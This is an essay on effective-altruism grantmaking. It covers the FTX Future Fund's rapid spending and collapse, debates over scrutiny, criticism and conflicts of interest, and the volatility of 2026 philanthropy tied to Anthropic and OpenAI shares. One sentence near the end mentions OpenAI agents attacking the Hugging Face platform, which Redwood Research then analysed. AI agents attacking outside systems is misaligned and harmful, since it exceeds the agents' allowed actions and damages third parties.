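MacAskill had seen people drop plans because one person strongly objected and going ahead felt irresponsible. He had also seen members use the unilateralist's curse to argue against any competition between EA organisations. He thought the harmful projects people mentioned to him mostly came from those who wanted power or did not care what others thought. If so, a norm of consulting others mainly restrains people who are already careful.

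The regranting programme combined the two arrangements. Any regrantor could propose a grant, including ones a committee might have missed, and the staff could veto it. Beckstead and colleagues reported that their screening had stopped a few harmful or inappropriate grants, but accepted that it might also have stopped some good ones when they were unsure of the risks.

### How long to look at a grant

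Linch Zhang had some experience of both kinds of mistake. He had worked part-time since January for the Long-Term Future Fund, an older fund unconnected to FTX's Future Fund despite the similar name. In May, he explained in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (Zhang 2022) why he had stopped agonising over individual grants. Everyone at his fund was part-time, and most of his colleagues also worked long hours in other jobs.

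He sorted grants into good, bad and marginal. Investigating the good and bad ones further rarely changes the decision. Some marginal grants might turn out to be excellent or harmful, and these deserve more investigation if it would settle the question. Most marginal grants are just close to the funding bar, so wrongly funding or rejecting one matters little.

An extra hour spent evaluating a grant is worth the chance that it changes the decision multiplied by the value of the change. If one hour in 50 changes the decision, and a mistake on a grant near the bar wastes $5,000, the hour is worth $100. If the mistake would do $250,000 of damage, the hour is worth $5,000. Zhang thought that an hour spent finding excellent new projects, or helping the best grantees, was usually worth more than an hour spent on a typical marginal grant. He didn't enjoy this conclusion, because it meant that people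 who were trying hard to help got less attention than he felt they deserved.

Zhang pointed out that the argument depends on the grantmaker having good judgement. Grantmakers with poor judgement will not improve much by taking longer over each application. They find out that they are bad at the job from senior colleagues, from other members, or by checking what their past grants achieved. Michael Plant, a commenter, asked how often grantmakers agreed with each other. He suggested that if they agreed on the best grants, less busy people could make nearly the same choices and have time to give feedback.

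If Zhang was right, a fund that decides quickly needs to check carefully afterwards. Parker Whitfill, a reader of the Future Fund's July update, suggested that the fund compare projects that only just qualified with those that only just missed out, or make some decisions at random, and then assess all the projects a few years later, including the rejected ones. The fund already scored its applications, so the first comparison would have been fairly easy to set up. The fund planned to review the regranting programme in October. In November FTX collapsed and the fund's staff resigned.

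Zhang also said that he had at first withdrawn from any decision in which he had even a small conflict of interest. He came to think this made decisions worse, because the person who knew an applicant often knew the most about the work. By May he would always withdraw if he had a romantic relationship with the applicant, very probably if they worked or lived together, and probably if they were close friends. Otherwise he disclosed the connection and stayed. He also tried not to become too friendly with people he funded. These rules are sensible, but they rely on grantmakers to report their own friendships and judge how close they are.

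### Klee's case for slowing down

In September 2022, Klee argued in *The FTX Future Fund needs to slow its charitable spending way down* that the sums were harming the movement regardless of what checks the fund made. He wrote that people used to join expecting to give money, and now they expected to get it. He asked why a young member would choose to earn $40,000 negotiating mosquito net prices if the people they respected treated a $500,000 essay as equally important.

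An entrant with a one in 50 chance of winning $500,000 can expect $10,000 on average, so a prize should not be treated as a salary. An organiser of the prediction contest that Klee had criticised replied that hardly anyone writes essays full-time, and was more worried about talented people drifting into community building. The organiser also thought that most funders receive proposals like the ones Klee disliked but keep them private. This is a problem for Klee, because he was judging applications that nobody had yet funded and could not tell from them what a funder's checks would have let through.

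His doubts about AI safety were more specific. He argued that people at OpenAI, Facebook, Google or a Chinese university would shape advanced AI, not people on the Forum. One reader replied that companies would probably listen if anyone had a good solution, but that good solutions were lacking. Another, who had managed AI research funding at DARPA, the American defence research agency, considered AI a greater threat than all others combined and thought that even badly spent money was worthwhile. Klee asked him whether he had never seen a small team make good progress, attract money and staff from above, and then slow down. Klee's point applies even if the threat is as serious as the reader believed, because a larger problem does not make a field any better at using money.

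Another reader said it is easy to accuse a movement of spending too quickly and hard to accuse it of spending too slowly, much as MacAskill had argued. After the collapse, Klee said FTX had been "spending money like they stole it" and that he stood by his article even more. The fraud revealed where the money came from, but it is not evidence about whether the fund chose its grants well.

### Wytham Abbey

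The purchase that drew the most criticism was Wytham Abbey, a fifteenth-century manor house near Oxford. CEA's parent charity, now called Effective Ventures, bought it in 2022 for about £15 million as a venue for workshops and conferences. The grant for the purchase came from Open Philanthropy, not the Future Fund.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the project, gave his reasons on the Forum that December, after members asked about it. He thought a few days of concentrated discussion among the right people could be extremely valuable, and that a dedicated venue would make such events easier to hold. The charity could also sell the house later and get much of the money back. He had considered how the purchase would look, but thought members should care more about what was good than about what looked good. Critics answered that a movement that had asked people to weigh spending by how many mosquito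 nets it could buy had bought something like a palace. Some also objected that the charity had not explained the purchase without being asked.

Cotton-Barratt was right to distinguish the house's price from its cost. If the charity kept the house for two years and sold it for what it had paid, the main costs would be upkeep and the return that £15 million could have earned elsewhere, about £1.5 million at 5% a year. If 2,000 guests stayed in that time (a made-up figure), that would be £750 each before upkeep. If the house sold for a fifth less than its purchase price, the £3 million loss would raise that figure to £2,250. A funder can estimate all this and compare it with the price of a hotel. The value of the conversations is much harder to estimate, especially if their purpose was to reduce risks decades away.

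Wytham Abbey therefore fits poorly with the view that haste was the problem, because Open Philanthropy paid for the house. Zhang described Open Philanthropy as having a reputation for careful people who thought hard about every opportunity, and the Future Fund as having a reputation for being bold and willing to spend a lot on big ideas. More time for scrutiny would have helped with the survey and the resale value, but the disagreement was about how much the events were worth and how much appearances mattered.

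Effective Ventures put the house up for sale in 2024. By then the movement had lost its second-largest donor, and an expense that seemed reasonable in early 2022 had become harder to justify, so the sale does not prove that buying the house was a mistake.

### Who would tell a funder that it was wrong?

In a comment on Beckstead's post, Peter Wildeford said it was hard to criticise the Future Fund's grants when the fund had not disclosed many of them. Bankman-Fried agreed, but said he was confused about where complaints about unspecified grants were coming from. The fund put its public grants online with the July update, which addressed much of Wildeford's point.

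Rosenfeld's concern, that people might not criticise those who paid them, was harder to deal with. About ten members of the movement developed it in a long anonymous essay, mostly written before FTX collapsed and published in January 2023. They worked mainly on catastrophic risks, and most had insecure grant-funded jobs or were living on savings while applying for funding. They said the movement welcomed "shallow" criticism, such as technical corrections in its own vocabulary, but not "deep" criticism of its basic methods or prominent people. They accepted that funders were sincere in asking for disagreement, but a few closely connected organisations paid for nearly everything, so they thought it safer to keep quiet than to test whether criticism would harm their funding.

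Their reasoning applies even if no funder is vindictive. If three funders each have a 20% chance of holding an essay against its author and decide separately, the chance that all three do is under 1%. If they share opinions about people, it could be as high as 20%. MacAskill valued close communication between funders as a defence against harmful projects, but it also makes it riskier to annoy any one of them.

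Other evidence suggests that people could still criticise effective altruism and its funders. MacAskill counted three to five critical or self-critical posts among the ten most highly rated on the Forum. The Future Fund gave $100,000 towards prizes for criticism of effective altruism, and Beckstead offered a form for anonymous complaints about its grants. Habryka, who published some of the harshest warnings about the new money in May, ran an organisation that received $2 million from the same fund.

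The anonymous group would reply that Habryka was already well known and trusted. Its own examples involved outsiders. One member had entered the criticism contest under a pseudonym, with an essay about conflicts of interest and cryptocurrency billionaires, and had won nothing. Another had posted a comment giving reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried, received many downvotes, and eventually deleted it. Most contest entries win nothing, so the essay's failure is weak evidence. The comment is better evidence, though it shows criticism being punished by readers rather than funders. Nobody can count the essays that people decided not to write. But whether or not the group's fear was justified, it harmed funders by depriving them of one of the few ways to learn that they were wrong.

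### Grantmakers in 2026

Four years later, the people giving away AI wealth have more experience, and some have changed their methods. Manifund, which also runs a regranting scheme, publishes each regrantor's name, the recipient, the amount and the reasons for the grant, and sends applicants who need privacy to other funders. This lets others check a regrantor's record, but it also brings the flattery and tailored proposals that Gavin feared.

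There are also more grantmakers, though many are new to the work. A reader of *Some things I noticed while larping as a grantmaker*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, remarked that many people were becoming temporary grantmakers by joining a funding round, regranting or earning enough from company shares to start giving. The post advised them to work out which projects should exist and make them happen, instead of waiting for applications. The writer thought that in some areas nobody was paying attention and excellent opportunities were being lost.

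In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a conversation from July 2026, the political theorist Rob Reich said that rich people in Silicon Valley want their giving to be highly effective, want to spend the money in their lifetimes, and don't want a large staff. He thought they could usually have two of the three. The Future Fund wanted all three, and its four staff relied on advisers, regrantors and quick decisions to manage it. Reich's solution was for donors to give large sums to organisations that already employ grantmakers, such as Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

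Those organisations are still small for the job. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said it had operated at about a tenth of the Gates Foundation's scale in 2025. He thought $40 billion a year was a reasonable but very uncertain estimate of new giving. Muehlhauser had suggested $30 million to $100 million for a new grantmaker's first year. At that rate, giving away $40 billion in a year would take between 400 and 1,300 new grantmakers. Hiring them would be slow, because experienced grantmakers have to assess the candidates. Beckstead had given a similar reason for not hiring anyone to write feedback in 2022, when he was looking for far fewer people.

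Much of the money will not need that kind of attention. Reich suggested that donors who were unsure what to do give a substantial share to GiveDirectly, which hands cash to poor households, or to another charity GiveWell recommends. Berger also estimated that cuts to American foreign aid in 2025 left a gap of roughly $40 billion a year, which new donors could help fill.

AI safety has no equivalent of GiveDirectly, and Berger expected the increase in the speed and scale of giving in the field to be historically large. He also expected new donors to defer to existing organisations much less than half the time. About half of the money belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which he said would not defer to Coefficient Giving at all. Having more separate funders should make it less likely that one mistake affects all the funding, and a critic rejected by one funder can apply to another. But a researcher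 who wants to publish an unfavourable study of OpenAI's models may now be hoping for a grant from a foundation whose wealth comes from OpenAI.

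## Could the money be relied on?

Berger's estimate of $40 billion a year for 2026 and MacAskill's of $2 billion a year for 2022 share a weakness. Both multiply the value of a few very large shareholdings by a rate of spending, so both change whenever the share prices do. MacAskill wrote that the movement's funding could fall, "especially if FTX crashes". Todd had called his own total very uncertain, and Habryka had warned that donors might withdraw.

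These warnings were about falling asset prices or donors changing their minds. If a donor's shares halve in value, next year's grants shrink but last year's are safe. Grantees are much worse off if the money belonged to someone else all along, a possibility none of these three writers raised in 2022.

### The surplus shrinks

In May 2022 MacAskill thought that GiveWell would have more money than it could use even if it lowered its standards. But by the middle of the year GiveWell (2022) expected to receive only $500 million to $600 million, while its researchers thought they could find up to $750 million of grants that were at least six times as cost-effective as giving cash.

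Open Philanthropy had tentatively planned to give $500 million through GiveWell in 2022 but cut this to $350 million as markets fell. GiveWell also expected less from other donors. Its researchers had found far more good projects than in 2021, when they identified about $500 million of grants. GiveWell could have managed either change alone. If Open Philanthropy had given the full $500 million, GiveWell's income would have been $650 million to $750 million, close to what it wanted to spend. The lower income would also have been enough if GiveWell had found only as many good projects as the year before.

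Open Philanthropy's $350 million was more than the $300 million it had given in 2021, though less than it had planned. Because of the shortfall, GiveWell expected to raise its bar from six times as good as cash to ten times, a bigger change than the one from seven to eight that Todd reported. Most of its 2021 grants had been at least eight times as good as cash, so some projects it had funded that year would now fall below the bar. It also considered looking for money only after its researchers had recommended a grant, so that charities would not count on funds that might never arrive.

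In the discussion that followed, a fundraiser who admitted bias argued that the movement should stop worrying about an overhang and find more donors. Another commenter blamed the shortage on the falling market and defended the risk that donors had taken. Most investors avoid large gambles because a second million dollars adds less to a person's comfort than the first, but an altruist has less reason to avoid them, since a second million given to charity may help about as many people as the first. Donors who reason this way will hold riskier assets than other people, as the movement's donors did with cryptocurrency and Facebook shares, so they will lose more in bad years and gain more in good ones.

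That is reasonable as long as charities can grow and shrink without loss. A charity that trains fifty nurses in a good year and dismisses them in a bad one has wasted much of the training. The fundraiser wanted the donors to keep their shares, and proposed recruiting many people who would give from their salaries, which fall less than shares do in a crash.

### November 2022

When FTX failed, the whole Future Fund team resigned. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants, that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business behind the fund, and that the fund would likely fail to honour many of its existing grant commitments. They gave no total or breakdown by cause, but the fund had listed safe AI first among its interests, so AI safety researchers were almost certainly among the people left without promised money.

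Grantees who had already received their money were at risk too. When a company goes bankrupt, the people winding it up can try to repay its creditors by demanding the return of money it gave away, which is called a clawback. This happened to Future Fund grants, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026).

Open Philanthropy could not simply replace the Future Fund, because its own assets had fallen. Karnofsky announced that it would pause most new longtermist commitments while it decided how far to raise its bar for funding. It ended the pause in early 2023 and adopted a higher bar. By projections from earlier in 2022, losing the Future Fund's minimum of $100 million a year removed 29% of expected longtermist giving, before counting Open Philanthropy's losses.

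### What the collapse showed

The clearest lesson was the risk of depending on one donor. People had planned careers, offices and new organisations around money that came mostly from one company, whose value outsiders could not check.

A risk like this should affect donors and grantees differently. Suppose a fortune has a 20% chance of disappearing each year. A dollar that the donor keeps for a year at 5% interest is worth 84 cents on average (0.8 × $1.05), so the donor should give now unless next year's projects are about a fifth better. But a laboratory that signs a three-year lease has only a 51% chance that its funder will still be rich when the lease ends. So MacAskill was right that rich donors had reason to hurry, but their grantees had just as much reason to avoid long commitments.

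That reasoning holds only if the money is the donor's to risk. A commenter on the resignation statement pointed out that Bankman-Fried seemed to think the worst outcome of a bold gamble was zero, when it could leave the world worse off, as it had left FTX's customers. MacAskill's warning about unlimited harm applied to the donor as well as the projects.

The comments also showed that some members had distrusted Bankman-Fried for years. A former employee of Alameda Research, his trading firm, wrote that the firm had made perhaps $10 million to $30 million from price differences in Japan, then lost nearly all of it through bad trades and poor management before many staff left in 2018. The employee had told a few people that Bankman-Fried belonged in jail and assumed they thought this was an exaggeration. Another commenter had asked around in 2021 and heard only that the early staff had left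 on bad terms.

Habryka wrote that almost everyone he had asked told him to assume that Bankman-Fried lied more than most people, and that they seemed afraid of retaliation and wanted him to keep the details secret. None of them expected large-scale fraud. Lightcone, the organisation Habryka ran, still took the Future Fund's money, partly because that left other funders with more to spend elsewhere and partly because he expected fewer conditions. But he encouraged Lightcone to use a different funder for a loan to buy property, because he did not want a long relationship with FTX. His caution about the loan was sensible, but clawbacks meant that even a one-off grant tied its recipient to FTX more than it appeared to.

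A reader suggested that grantees publicly state any doubts about a funder when they accept its money. Accepting a grant would then not look like an endorsement, and a funder that punished honest grantees would damage its reputation. The suggestion would not have helped people who had promised to keep what they knew secret, but their silence gives some support to Rosenfeld's fear that a movement might be slow to criticise the people it depended on.

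Bankman-Fried also undermined the idea that frugality was hard to fake. Supporters liked to mention that he drove a Toyota Corolla and slept on a bean bag. Habryka had complained privately to some of them because he was confident they knew Bankman-Fried lived in one of the most expensive properties in the Bahamas. CitizenTen and Kuhn had worried about people faking altruism to get grants, but paid little attention to whether a donor's image might be misleading.

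### What it did not show

Free dinners, student retreats and generous stipends did not cause the fraud at FTX, which would have failed in the same way if the Future Fund had spent all its money on mosquito nets. Rosenfeld had feared that extravagance would damage the movement's reputation. The collapse damaged it badly, but because of how a donor had made his money rather than how organisers had spent it.

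The collapse also came too early to test most of the predictions. Habryka had expected schemers to surround the movement's leaders within five years, and Kuhn had expected opportunists to take over gradually, but FTX went bankrupt only six months after their warnings. If insincere people had started arriving, the bankruptcy removed much of their reason to join. Hawking's complaint did not depend on FTX, since student groups kept recruiting with money from Open Philanthropy. Banerjee made similar criticisms the next year.

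FTX's collapse doesn't support the case for spending quickly either. Anything the Future Fund had saved would have vanished, but the money it gave away was in effect partly FTX customers' money. Giving it away faster would have left those customers with larger losses and grantees with larger sums to return.

### The new fortunes

In *The third wave of American philanthropy* (May 2026), Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, predicted that hundreds of billions of dollars would soon become available for charity. She started with the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI, then worth about $220 billion, and added the Anthropic founders' 80% pledge and Anthropic's matching of its employees' donations.

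In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) put her total at about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give away $37 billion, the bottom of the $37 billion to $100 billion range quoted in the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work*. At that rate, donors would need $1 trillion in assets to give away $100 billion a year, so the top of the range requires either much higher share prices or much faster giving.

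Estimates of the founders' pledge alone rose quickly in 2026. In January Forbes estimated that each of the seven founders had $3.7 billion (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*), which would put 80% of their combined fortunes at about $21 billion. Transformer estimated the pledge at $37.8 billion in March, and *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) gave the figure in its title by October. The Associated Press put it at $112 billion, based on the $83 a share at which Anthropic sold stock to the public in November.

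Anthropic's shares reached $115.10 on 19 November, their first day of trading, fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November and hit a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. In the eight days to 3 December, the value of the founders' pledge rose by about $65 billion, more than twice what Bankman-Fried and Wang had been worth together.

Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, explained that two other sources of money depend on the same price. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. Employees have pledged stock worth an estimated $23 billion at $95 a share. Anthropic gives up to three shares for each one an employee donates, so it would add about $53 billion at that price. The table shows each amount at three prices.

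| | At $73.85 (lowest) | At $83 (offer price) | At $122.18 (highest) | When much of it could move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $63 billion | $70 billion | $103 billion | No timetable |
| Employees' pledges and matching | $59 billion | $66 billion | $98 billion | Spring 2027 |
| Founders' pledge | $100 billion | $112 billion | $165 billion | Between mid-2027 and late 2027 |
| Total | $222 billion | $248 billion | $366 billion | |

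Even the lowest total is more than the $150 billion or so that Ransohoff's estimate left for everything except the OpenAI Foundation, though she was writing before Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund. The fund may also grow, because Anthropic's board can add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by 50% above a set level. At its record, the share price was about $2 short of the level that would allow the first addition.

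Very little of this money could reach a charity in 2026. Agreements with the banks that arranged the listing prevent most employees from selling or donating most of their shares for up to 180 days, and the founders for up to a year, although some shares can be sold or donated earlier. Many employees will also put their shares into donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on to charities.

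### Is Anthropic's money sounder than FTX's?

The case for relying on the money is mainly that Anthropic has a real product and real revenue, as Transformer pointed out. Jeff Kaufman, who had defended MacAskill's reasoning about outreach in 2022, added that nobody could claw back gifts of shares that employees had earned legitimately, even if the whole industry collapsed. A charity would then receive a smaller gift the next year, but would not have to return the previous year's.

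Outsiders can also now check the company's accounts, which they could not do with FTX. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports from the company's filing that revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, up 47% from the second, with an operating loss of $567 million. At the end of September Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, before the listing raised another $81.3 billion. With these finances, it is unlikely to disappear within a year.

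Anthropic's long-term position depends on growth. It has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $68 billion a year, and $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months. Anthropic can afford this if customers keep spending more, but otherwise its shares could lose most of their value even if no one has acted dishonestly.

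The investment firm Truist looked at 32 of the largest listings ever and found that more than half fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year, according to a CBS report reprinted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). If Anthropic's shares fell to half their offer price, the total in the table would be $124 billion.

Bankman-Fried's fortune collapsed, but the founders' pledges would still be enormous at half their value. The greater risk may be that the founders don't keep their promise. In its filing, Anthropic described the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled when to give or to whom. David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy, but he expected the founders to follow through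 eventually. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has criticised effective altruism harshly, also trusted Anthropic's staff to keep most of their promises.

The history of giving by technology executives is less reassuring. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, said in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report carried by KSL, that few of them had "actually managed to empty the safe". But he thought AI wealth might be given away faster, because its owners believe the next few years will be both dangerous and promising.

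Donors who keep their promises may still choose causes that effective altruists would not. The American treasury secretary said in November that at least one Anthropic founder would soon give money to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. Berger told Smith that he had "basically no idea" how much of the new money would come through Coefficient Giving, because each potential donor would decide individually.

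### OpenAI's delayed listing

The OpenAI Foundation's stake is the largest part of the new money, and it is still harder to value and sell. In June OpenAI filed confidentially to list its shares, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026. By 1 December the company was aiming for the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times report. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi were more doubtful. In late November they gave OpenAI a 28% chance of announcing a listing by June 2027, down from over 50% at the start of the month, according to Teleborsa's *OpenAI, IPO potrebbe slittare a fine 2027* (2026).

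OpenAI was also struggling to raise money privately. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it was asking for up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had given investors more time to decide. Its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its forecast. These figures come from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI's latest quarterly operating loss was about $13.5 billion, roughly 24 times Anthropic's.

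At $1.25 trillion, a 26% stake is worth $325 billion, far more than in May, so by this measure the delay has cost the foundation nothing. But a stake is useful to charities only when somebody buys it. To give away a tenth of its assets each year, the foundation would have to find buyers for $32.5 billion of shares, more than OpenAI was struggling to raise in December. This is not impossible, since private investors had put $122 billion into OpenAI earlier in the year, but the foundation would be competing with the company for the same buyers. It could give away shares directly, but a malaria charity could not pay for nets with shares it couldn't sell.

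Adding the OpenAI stake to the Anthropic totals gives between $547 billion and $691 billion on paper. A tenth of that is $55 billion to $69 billion a year, well inside Ransohoff's range. If OpenAI's valuation and Anthropic's offer price both halved, the figure would be about $29 billion, which is below her range but still about 14 times what Coefficient Giving expects to give in 2026. A total loss like FTX's is less likely than charities planning for $60 billion and getting $30 billion, or getting the money three years late.

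### One industry

Anthropic and OpenAI are rivals, but investors often judge them together. Teleborsa wrote that Anthropic's weak first week had probably lowered the odds of an OpenAI listing. Exame reported that worries about the cost of AI had hurt Anthropic's offering, as well as Google, Meta and Nvidia. Participants in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* had already heard that the estimates rested on "two specific and potentially volatile companies".

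Effective altruism's older money is exposed to the same risk. Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook, now Meta, and he and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic. KSL reported that they had moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not profit personally. That removes a conflict of interest but does not spread the risk. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for this kind of work in future. GiveWell is planning around other people's expectations of a rising market, as it was in early 2022.

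This dependence has some advantage for AI safety, because the field would have the most money if AI kept advancing quickly, which is when it would need money most. If the companies failed because their technology disappointed, there would be less money but probably also less danger. Global health does not have this advantage, because children will need malaria nets whatever happens to AI.

Some AI safety work aims to slow AI companies down or expose their faults, and its success might lower the value of the shares that fund it. Coefficient Giving is already the main funder of much of the field, and has asked others to help correct its blind spots. It gave Redwood Research $36 million in November 2025, and OpenAI brought Redwood in to analyse its agents' attack on the software platform Hugging Face the following summer. Donations from wealthy AI employees could make the field less reliant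 on Coefficient Giving but more reliant on the AI industry.

Some organisations have decided they can't take the money. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it refuses donations from AI companies and their executives, and has turned down other gifts to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, does take money from the large laboratories. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on donations from laboratory employees. For a group like METR, the new money is useful mainly if it frees other donors to pay for work that AI employees should not fund.

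Charities outside AI are preparing for a possible boom in donations, with differing levels of risk. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, said that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder, and he hopes for support from many medium-sized donors. GiveDirectly has raised money to build a supply chain for mobile phones, which poor households need to receive its transfers. The phones cost about $15 each, which GiveDirectly usually deducts from the first payment. This approach is fairly safe because the charity can adjust how many phones it buys as donations rise or fall.
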